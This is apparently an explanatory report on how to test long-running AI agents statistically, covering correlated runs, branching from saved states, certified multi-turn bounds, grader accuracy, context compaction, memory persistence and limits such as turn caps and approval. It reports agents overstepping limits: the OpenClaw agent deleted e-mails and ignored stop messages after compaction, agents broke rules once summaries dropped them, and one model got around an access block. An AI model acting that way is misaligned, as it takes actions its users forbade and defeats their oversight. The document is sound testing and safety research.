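Correlations this high do occur. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, the correlation between two runs of one task is about two-thirds. METR runs each task six times, and at that correlation six runs provide about as much information as 1.4 independent runs. METR's confidence intervals allow for this by repeatedly resampling families of related tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, as described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*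 (2026). Resampling single attempts as if they were independent would make the intervals too narrow.

A sample with no failures supports a claim only about runs of the length tested. If the parcel agent gets through 3,000 queues of 100 steps without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate for such queues is below about 0.1%. If the hazard per step stays constant, the limit for 1,000 steps would be about 1%. Nobody has settled whether it does, so the 1% figure depends on an assumption about 900 untested steps.

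### The shortage of long tests

METR's task suite, the best-known attempt to measure long agent work, has this problem. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current suite in January 2026, and only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models already solve most of it. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

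Six runs of each of five tasks make 30 runs. If the correlation between runs of the same task were two-thirds, as in the GPT-5 example, the 30 runs would provide about as much evidence as seven independent runs. Even if the agent completed all 30, the tester could conclude only that it fails on fewer than about 35% of such tasks. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so 16 hours of human work may take an agent an afternoon.

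A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that METR's suite has too many short tasks and too few long ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 94% of the tasks that take people between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, so its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks of under four minutes adds almost no information. The post calls for tasks of 16 hours to five days and considers the shortage easy to fix with money.

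More money would help, but long tasks are difficult to add for several reasons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, so timing a five-day task with three people would mean paying for 15 working days. A full evaluation already takes one to two weeks, partly because the software that runs the tasks breaks and people have to review suspicious runs. METR also requires each task to be one coherent piece of work that can't be split among several people, so solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

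The rule makes sense for measuring difficulty, but it leaves out the parcel agent, which works through many small jobs in one context. Its designers want to know whether it handles the 900th parcel as well as the first. They can't learn this from any result on METR's suite, but they can test it cheaply by joining short cases together, without timing any people.

### Continuing from saved states

Many failures happen late, after a particular sequence of events, and a tester who starts every run from the beginning uses most of the test budget on early steps such as greetings and order numbers. Nakash and colleagues built DIVERT, a tool that starts from the middle instead. It first runs some ordinary conversations between an agent and a simulated customer. Before every customer message, it saves the complete state of the test, including the conversation, the agent's memory, the simulated customer's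 state and the database that the tools use.

A language model then reads a finished conversation and picks the customer message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most. Another prompt produces three alternative messages that keep the customer's goal but challenge the agent in a new way. DIVERT picks the one least similar to the original, restores the saved state, inserts the new message and runs the conversation to its end. It can then branch again from the new conversation.

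In one example, an airline customer wanted to cancel a reservation but could not prove she had insurance, and the agent correctly handed the case to a human. DIVERT went back to that point and had the customer supply an insurance confirmation number. This time the agent cancelled the reservation, although the airline's records showed no insurance.

The main comparison used 12 trajectories per task, either 12 complete runs or 8 complete runs and 4 branches. The agent was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and the figures are averages over the airline, retail and telecom parts of the benchmark.

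| Method | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 complete runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 runs, 4 branches with ordinary replies | 15.1 | 75 |
| 8 runs, 4 branches with challenging replies | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, choosing the least similar reply | 16.2 | 81 |

The full method found 19% more failures for the same amount of agent output, but it exposed only three more failing tasks. The difference was larger for airline tasks when there were few complete runs. Six complete runs exposed 40 failing tasks and used 1.1 million tokens, while two complete runs with four branches exposed 43 and used 1.0 million. Going from four complete runs to six exposed no new failing tasks.

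The savings are modest partly because later queries send more text. In the earlier example of a ten-step trajectory whose queries send 55 units of text, starting at step seven skips six of the ten queries but only 21 of the 55 units. The method also needs a simulated environment, because testers can't restore a real payment system to an earlier state.

The simulated customer may have caused some of the additional failures. One check found that 28% of ordinary simulated messages and 25% of DIVERT's messages were off target. If the customer asks for the wrong thing and the agent provides it, a benchmark that accepts only one final state will count the run as failed.

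The branches also share their beginnings, so they are not independent. If a tester produces 1,000 continuations, with a correlation of 0.5 between those from the same saved state, the formula for grouped runs gives the following values.

| Saved states | Continuations from each | Worth in independent trajectories | Approximate limit if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 10 | 182 | 1.6% |
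| 500 | 2 | 667 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

With ten saved states, even a million continuations would give an average only as precise as one from 20 independent trajectories, because continuations from the same state are correlated. Saving more states improves the estimate much more than continuing each one more often.

The failure rate among DIVERT's branches also overstates the rate in real use, because the tool chooses the most sensitive moment and the most unusual reply. A tester who wants a rate has to record how often ordinary runs reach the saved states, then continue the conversations from there with ordinary replies. Suppose 20 of 1,000 simulated conversations include a failed identity check followed by a demand for money, and the tester continues each of these ten times. If 4 of the 200 continuations end in a wrong payment, the estimated rate of failure by this route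 is 2% × 2%, or 1 in 2,500 conversations. The 1,000 original conversations would probably have contained no such failure. But ordinary replies exposed the fewest failing tasks in the comparison, so a tester who needs both a rate and a list of faults should run both kinds of branch.

### Certified limits for conversations

A claim about any user would naturally rest on a *certificate*, a proven limit on how badly a system can behave for every input in a stated set. Let p be the lowest chance that a model stays safe for one more turn, across all conversations that have been safe so far and all permitted user messages. Then the chance of staying safe for k turns is at least p^k, even if the user adapts to the replies, because p already describes the worst case.

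The limit quickly becomes too low to be useful. With p = 0.95, it is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on it in two ways.

The first uses the fact that conversations tend to stay on one subject for a while. Liu and colleagues turned 500 safe conversations into vectors and grouped them into four clusters. They estimated separately how likely the model is to stay safe when a conversation remains in one cluster and when it moves to another. In their example, a 20-turn conversation moves three times, and the model has a 98% chance of staying safe at each ordinary turn and a 70% chance at each move. The limit is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or 0.24, compared with 0.12 from p^k with p = 0.9. However, the gain depends on how often the conversation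 moves, which a hostile user may be able to influence. With ten moves the limit would be 0.02, worse than the simple product.

The second improvement introduces a safety margin, the distance between the current conversation and the nearest unsafe one. A system has *safety persistence* if, at every turn, the conversation has a probability of at least β of staying safe and keeping a set share of its margin. The chance of staying safe for k turns is then at least β^k. Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement whenever β is greater than p, but under their definitions β can't exceed p, because staying safe and keeping the margin can't be more likely than staying safe. The published estimates for Llama-2 are 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, a difference that must come from how the researchers estimated them.

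The formula that combines both ideas has a similar problem. It multiplies the cluster limit by β once per move, which can only lower that limit, yet at five turns the paper reports 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for clusters alone. The published certificates may therefore be somewhat too high.

Even at face value, these guarantees are weak. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models tested, the certified chance of staying safe was 0.55 over 5 turns and 0.32 over 10. For Llama-2 over 20 turns, it was 0.02. In trials of an attack that starts with harmless requests and gradually escalates, GPT-4o stayed safe 78% of the time over 5 turns and 62% over 10. All six models are from 2023 and 2024.

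The certificate also covers few users, because it applies only to those whose messages differ from a set of reference messages by at most five characters. That allows for typing errors but not for rewording. It doesn't cover the escalating attack, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, or a customer who words an ordinary complaint in her own way, so it doesn't support claims about typical users or about all users.

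Sampling also limits what such a method can certify. Liu and colleagues drew 100 samples per cluster. If all 100 are safe, the tester can claim a safety rate of 97% per turn, which gives 74% over ten turns. Certifying 99% over ten turns requires 99.9% per turn, or about 3,000 samples per cluster, all of them safe. The proof also requires a safety rate for the worst conversation in each cluster, but the samples come from particular conversations that may not include it.

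Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate bounds on the chance that a single response is acceptable, without sampling. Their program reads the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token and builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A fixed check then sorts finished responses into acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose 90% of the probability belongs to finished responses that pass, 4% to finished responses that fail, and 6% to unfinished responses. The chance of an acceptable response then lies between 90% and 96%, with no statistical uncertainty.

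This would make the refund agent's step test much more informative. Given a history in which the customer has failed the identity check, the tester could bound the probability of a wrong payment without running the step thousands of times. The method needs the model's internal probabilities, and Wadhwa and colleagues tested it on open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It covers only a single response, because it has no probabilities for what a customer will write next.

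Wadhwa and colleagues also apply the method to a random sample of prompts, which restores a statistical guarantee about a population. In their tests of private data leaks, insecure code and toxic language, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their collection were risky for every model. They mention that a 2025 framework by Wang and others, which certifies the risk of multi-turn conversations, also relies on sampling or random perturbation.

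| Guarantee | What it limits | Users it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean random sample | Average failure rate of whole trajectories | Typical users, if the sample resembles real use |
| Liu and colleagues | Chance of an unsafe turn within k turns | Users who stay within five characters of the reference messages |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, one prompt | Chance of an unacceptable response | Anyone who sends exactly that prompt |
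| Wadhwa and colleagues, sampled prompts | Share of prompts that are risky | Typical users of that collection of prompts |

### Forecasting the end from the beginning

If testers could predict from the first few turns how a conversation would end, they would not need to run the rest. In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained RECAST, a program that makes such forecasts from the text alone. After each turn, it gives a probability that the conversation will become unsafe in exactly one turn, in two turns, and so on up to a fixed number, and a probability that it will stay safe for at least that long. It compares the latest turn with the recent conversation and a summary of the older parts, and tracks how the combination changes.

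The researchers built 10,000 training conversations, half of them harmful, from published multi-turn attacks. They matched the lengths of harmful and harmless conversations, so RECAST could not succeed by counting turns. For the harmless half, they rewrote attacks so that the same sensitive subject came up in a legitimate context. RECAST predicted 88.3% of the failures, on average 2.41 turns before they happened, and had a false-alarm rate of 12.3%.

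These figures come from an equal mix of harmful and harmless conversations, which makes RECAST look more useful than it would be in a shop. Suppose one shop conversation in 1,000 goes wrong and the false-alarm rate stays the same for harmless ones. Among 100,000 conversations, RECAST would flag 88 of the 100 failures and about 12,300 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. RECAST was also trained on deliberate attacks, whose steps follow a plan, while the kettle customer and the agent may reach a failure that nobody intended.

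Forecasts could still help a tester spend a fixed budget. The tester might run every conversation for a few turns, finish all the flagged ones, and finish a random tenth of the others, counting each of these ten times. The estimated failure rate would be correct on average even if the forecasts were poor, because every conversation has a known chance of being finished. If the tester finished only the flagged conversations, they would miss at least the 11.7% of failures that RECAST does not predict, and would not know that they had missed them.

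### Reading the transcripts

These sample sizes assume that the tester recognises every failure. If the grader catches only a share c of failures and finds none in n runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(c · n) instead of 3/n. With a grader that catches half of failures, finding none in 300 runs rules out a failure rate above 2%, not 1%.

For whole trajectories, c is hard to keep high. A person who needs 15 minutes per transcript would take 7,500 hours to read 30,000 of them, nearly four years of full-time work. Language models read faster, but in *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven models lost up to 39 points of accuracy as transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, while the other five stayed level or improved. A tester therefore has to check the particular grader on transcripts as long as the real ones, for example by planting known failures early, in the middle and late. If the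 grader finds 60 out of 60 planted failures, its miss rate is below about 5%, at least for failures like the planted ones.

The choice of grader can change a result even for short conversations. Liu and colleagues judged the same attacks on Llama-2 with a list of suspicious keywords and with a trained classifier, and the share of five-turn conversations judged safe was 55% with one and 59% with the other. METR found that agents' measured performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. It doesn't publish time horizons at 99% reliability, partly because a few broken tasks could distort them. Grading errors could also distort a test of a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A grader that wrongly fails 1% of good runs would produce about 300 false failures in 30,000 runs, and someone would have to reread all of them.

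Feng and colleagues rely less on reading the trajectory by checking what the agent did. Every tool call in their system, VERA, passes through a gateway that records both the tool's true result and the result the agent received, which differ when an attacker has tampered with the result. At the end, a script compares these records and the final state of the environment with the violation that the test describes. Whether an agent fails a test for leaking a password therefore depends on whether it leaked the password, not on whether it says it did. The script works as well after 500 steps as after five. VERA's released collection contains 1,600 such tests in 124 categories of risk.

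Each script checks only for the violation its test is about, and it can be wrong or incomplete because a language model wrote it. Ordinary customer conversations have no such predefined violation. A shop could run scripts for its known rules, such as the refund total and the identity check, over all 30,000 conversations, and have people carefully read a random 300. If both find nothing, the shop can claim that breaches of the scripted rules occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, but its upper limit on the rate of any other kind of failure is 1%.

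## Limiting length, memory and tools to make testing feasible

A shop can restrict the situations its agent gets into instead of testing more of them. It might end every refund conversation after five turns, clear or shorten the agent's context, take away some of its tools, or have an employee approve every payment. Each restriction makes at least one of the five premises easier to defend, but also makes the service worse for customers in some way.

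### A cap on turns

With a cap of five turns, 20 kinds of message allow 20^5 = 3.2 million conversations instead of 10^13. Running each one once, at one per second, would take 37 days and still miss most wordings and most of the model's possible outputs. The cap helps step tests more, because they can start from only 168,421 different histories of message kinds, and a tester could run them all in two days at the same rate.

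The main benefit of the cap is that a sample can include every length a customer can reach. The shop no longer has to assume anything about the risk in longer conversations, and the context can't grow beyond what the tests covered. The cap doesn't reduce the sample size, since ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 still takes 3,000 clean runs, but it makes each run cheaper. With one query per turn, a five-turn conversation sends 15 units of text instead of 55.

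A cap on steps can also limit the damage from a mistake. An agent that errs at 1% of steps and never recovers takes 10.9 wrong steps on average in one run of 50 steps, but only 2.7 in total over five separate runs of ten steps. The chance of at least one mistake is 39.5% either way. If the agent repaired every mistake immediately, splitting the work would not change the average number of wrong steps.

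The message cap inconveniences customers with complicated cases, who have to start again or wait for an employee. A customer who knows she has only five messages may also put three complaints into one message, so the shop should take its test histories from conversations held with the cap in place. The cap also doesn't prevent five refunds of $90 in five conversations, and may even encourage them.

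### The Bing chat cap

Microsoft imposed a cap of this kind in February 2023, days after it opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. According to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*, the chatbot told one user that their marriage was unhappy and insisted to another that it was still 2022. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its intended tone. The company suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

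On 17 February Microsoft limited Bing Chat users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. It explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users objected, and four days after setting the limit Microsoft raised it to 6 turns per session. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, it admitted that its internal testing would not typically find long chat sessions. It also added a turn counter after realising that users could not easily tell when they would have to start again. The cap later rose from 10 to 15 turns, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, and to 30 on 1 June, according to Okemwa (2023) in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

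The case is good evidence that customers can hold longer conversations with a system than its developer ever tested, and that a company can impose a cap within days, without retraining the model. It is much weaker evidence that length caused the failures. Microsoft wrote that reaching the unintended tone took a lot of prompting, so the content of those sessions may have mattered as much as their length. None of the three posts gives a failure rate before or after the cap, so they don't show how much it helped. The usage figures don't show how much the cap restricted users either, because they leave out how many sessions fell between 5 turns and 50 messages.

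The increases in the cap also do not show that longer sessions had become safe. Microsoft was changing the product daily, and *The new Bing* (2023), its April account of the safety work, still listed the cap as a remedy for "conversational drift". Each increase also gave testers more possible conversations to cover. With 20 kinds of message, 6 turns allow 64 million conversations and 30 turns allow about 10^39.

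### What survives a reset

Microsoft cleared the context at the end of each Bing session, which makes every session start from the same point if the chatbot keeps nothing else. An agent also leaves information outside its context. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026), a paper on malicious instructions hidden in stored data, lists memories, document stores, workspace files, databases and the state of connected applications as places where information can persist. Stored information affects a later session only if it enters the context, either because the harness loads it by default or because the agent looks it up.

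For the refund agent, a customer who returns the next day might bring back the following.

| What survives the reset | How it returns |
|---|---|
| A refund in the payment records | The agent looks up the order |
| The agent's own note that the customer "passed the identity check" | The harness loads the note at the start |
| An e-mail that wrongly promised $160 | The customer quotes it |
| A task passed to another agent | The other agent sends back its result |

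The note is the most troublesome of these because, if the agent wrote it by mistake, the reset deletes the conversation that would have exposed the mistake but keeps the note. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes how state saved in one session can load in the next and spread to sibling agents. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for unsafe content that changes form in a summary and then influences later outputs.

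Attackers can exploit an agent's memory. *MemHarmBench* (2026) studies cases in which an agent stores an outsider's instruction as a rule and follows it in a later session. But *PerMIT* (2026) cites research in which shared state affected other users without any attacker.

Test runs that all start with an empty notes file and a clean database cover only customers who have never contacted the shop. If a third of real conversations come from returning customers, the sample leaves out a third of real use, however many runs it contains. The shop can wipe the notes between conversations, though customers then have to explain themselves again. It can't undo e-mails it has already sent, so it has to draw some of its starting states from real records.

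### Automatic summaries

Long-running agents can't simply start over when their context is nearly full, so their harnesses usually *compact* it, replacing the history with a model-written summary.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that she had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest e-mails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. She said this had worked on a "toy inbox", but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction (quoted in Willison, 2026). It started deleting e-mails and ignored several messages telling it to stop. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she had to end the program on the computer that hosted it. The explanation is Yue's own, and she was not sure of all of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the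 keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had tried to delete every instruction to be proactive and might have missed one.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, which reviewed an inbox under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". At 100,000 tokens the harness summarised the context, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted e-mails afterwards in 30. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and 28 of the 30 violations came from the other 75. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the violations to 13, so losing the instruction explains much of the problem but not all of it. The sessions came from 20 random seeds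 with five continuation messages each, so they may provide less evidence than 100 independent runs.

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 such instructions into long histories of three kinds. On average, the methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions. The methods may keep more in ordinary use, because the researchers joined an average of 128 separate conversations to reach 100,000 tokens of chat, and a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as out of date. But in coding runs that they had not joined together, with instructions from real users, no method kept more than 28.6%.

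*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, with summaries keeping 81% of 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6% of instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the prohibitions.

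They also ran stronger models on long programming and research tasks. In one benchmark, the agent must rebuild a program without copying the original, wrapping it or using the internet. Although the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints, the first summary dropped about one of these three rules on average, and the tenth about two. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to judge, scores barely changed with the frequency of compaction, so a tester who looked only at the scores would not have noticed the missing rules. This benchmark doesn't show that losing the rules caused cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first summary.

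Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested that link directly with seven models and nine rules, one of which limited purchases to $100. With the rule in view, no model broke it. After one summary, the models broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 47% without any rule. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not. For one model, Chen wrote the missing rule back into the summary and the violations stopped. Chen used very short summaries, which are more likely to lose a rule. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

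Rules did not decay when they were in the standing instructions, which some harnesses preserve word for word, or when the harness inserted them again after every summary, which added about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect the user's instructions in a separate list as they arrived, and over 90% survived. The refund agent's $100 limit should therefore be safe in a harness that uses one of these methods. None of these methods was designed to keep facts that aren't rules, such as the agent's knowledge that a particular customer failed the identity check two turns ago.

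A free-text summary thus keeps the context from growing, but it adds a model output that also needs testing. The shop could replace the summary with a fixed form containing five yes/no facts about the case. After every turn, the harness would discard the conversation and give the model the standing instructions, the form and the customer's latest message. Any two histories with the same form and latest message would then give the model the same input, so the tester could soundly treat them as one state when testing its next output. With 32 possible forms and 20 kinds of message, there would be 640 cases to test. However, the agent would forget anything the form doesn't record, such as the customer's explanation of why the claim is late, and Mittal's agents did worse when their history was shortened.

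### Fewer tools and fixed workflows

The kettle conversation contained four tool calls, which can go 40^4 = 2.56 million ways with 8 tools and 5 kinds of result. If the harness always looks up the order, verifies the customer, reads the policy and issues the refund in that sequence, and the model only talks to the customer, then only the results vary. That leaves 5^4 = 625 variants, which a tester can run in about ten minutes. Fixing the sequence of calls does most to support the premise that histories fall into a manageable number of classes. It also brings recorded histories closer to the ones a new version will reach, because both versions must follow the same sequence.

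Removing a tool can also rule out some sequence failures. Spera's leak, for example, can't happen if the agent can only send a standard confirmation to the address on the account.

The number of tools is a poor measure of how restricted an agent is. A single tool that runs any command allows almost everything, and OpenAI's long-running model got around a block on outside access. The inputs a tool accepts matter more. If the refund tool takes an amount and an order number, the tester has to check whether the agent ever enters the wrong amount or another customer's order. If it takes only the order number, reads the price from the database and refuses orders that don't belong to the verified account, neither mistake can result in a payment. But customers who want a replacement, or who paid partly with a gift card, don't fit this workflow and have to wait for an employee.

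### Human approval

Requiring approval for important steps lowers their failure rate. The purchasing agent that made ten important decisions, each wrong 1% of the time, failed in 9.6% of its runs. If an employee reviews every decision and rejects nine out of ten wrong ones, the figure falls to about 1%. Review also makes it easier to support the assumption that step rates combine in a known way, because the risk is now concentrated in a few known places. The share of wrong decisions that the reviewer rejects has to be measured, for example by mixing known bad requests in with the real ones. It may be lower for the agent's own mistakes, since a mistake with a convincing explanation is easier to approve.

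Like any grader, the employee will catch the five $90 refunds only if the screen also shows what the customer has already received.

Having an employee approve each refund causes delays and takes staff time. A customer who writes at night waits until morning. If the shop pays 50,000 refunds a year and each approval takes two minutes, approvals take about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time job. If the employee spends 15 minutes reading the whole conversation each time, they take 12,500 hours. And if only one request in 500 is wrong, it is tempting to approve them without looking. The shop can reserve approval for large or unusual payments, but then the others depend on the agent alone.

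### When a limit counts as evidence

A limit supports a claim about a system only if the model can't exceed that limit. Yue's approval requirement, "don't action until I tell you to", existed only as text in the context. A model may not follow an instruction even when it is still in the context, as in the 13 sessions where Wang and colleagues had just repeated one. The shop would need 30,000 clean runs to show that a model follows such an instruction in all but 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the limit was supposed to avoid that much testing.

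Tests with a mocked model are enough to verify that refunds require an employee's approval if the payment system itself refuses any refund without that approval on record and the agent has no tool that could change this check or record an approval.

Tests must use the same limit, with the same settings, that customers will face. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, the harness compacted the GPT models' context at 160,000 tokens, which happened 15 to 28 times per run. The models that compacted at 380,000 tokens did so at most twice on average. Since the rules disappeared gradually over successive summaries, a test at one setting provides little evidence about an agent deployed at the other. The summarising software also matters. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after a summary in Chen's own harness, but it broke one in 70% of runs with a summarising component from LangMem, a published toolkit.

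When the shop relaxes a limit, it can keep some of its evidence. Suppose 3,000 simulated conversations under a five-turn cap contained no failure, and the cap cut off 150 of them. To move to eight turns, the tester can restore those 150 from saved states and let them continue. If none fails, the shop again has 3,000 clean conversations and an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but only if about 5% of real customers go past the fifth turn. The evidence about those longer conversations comes from 150 runs, which can rule out a failure rate of 2% but nothing lower. If half of all customers used the extra turns, the shop would need many more long runs before it could claim 0.1% again.
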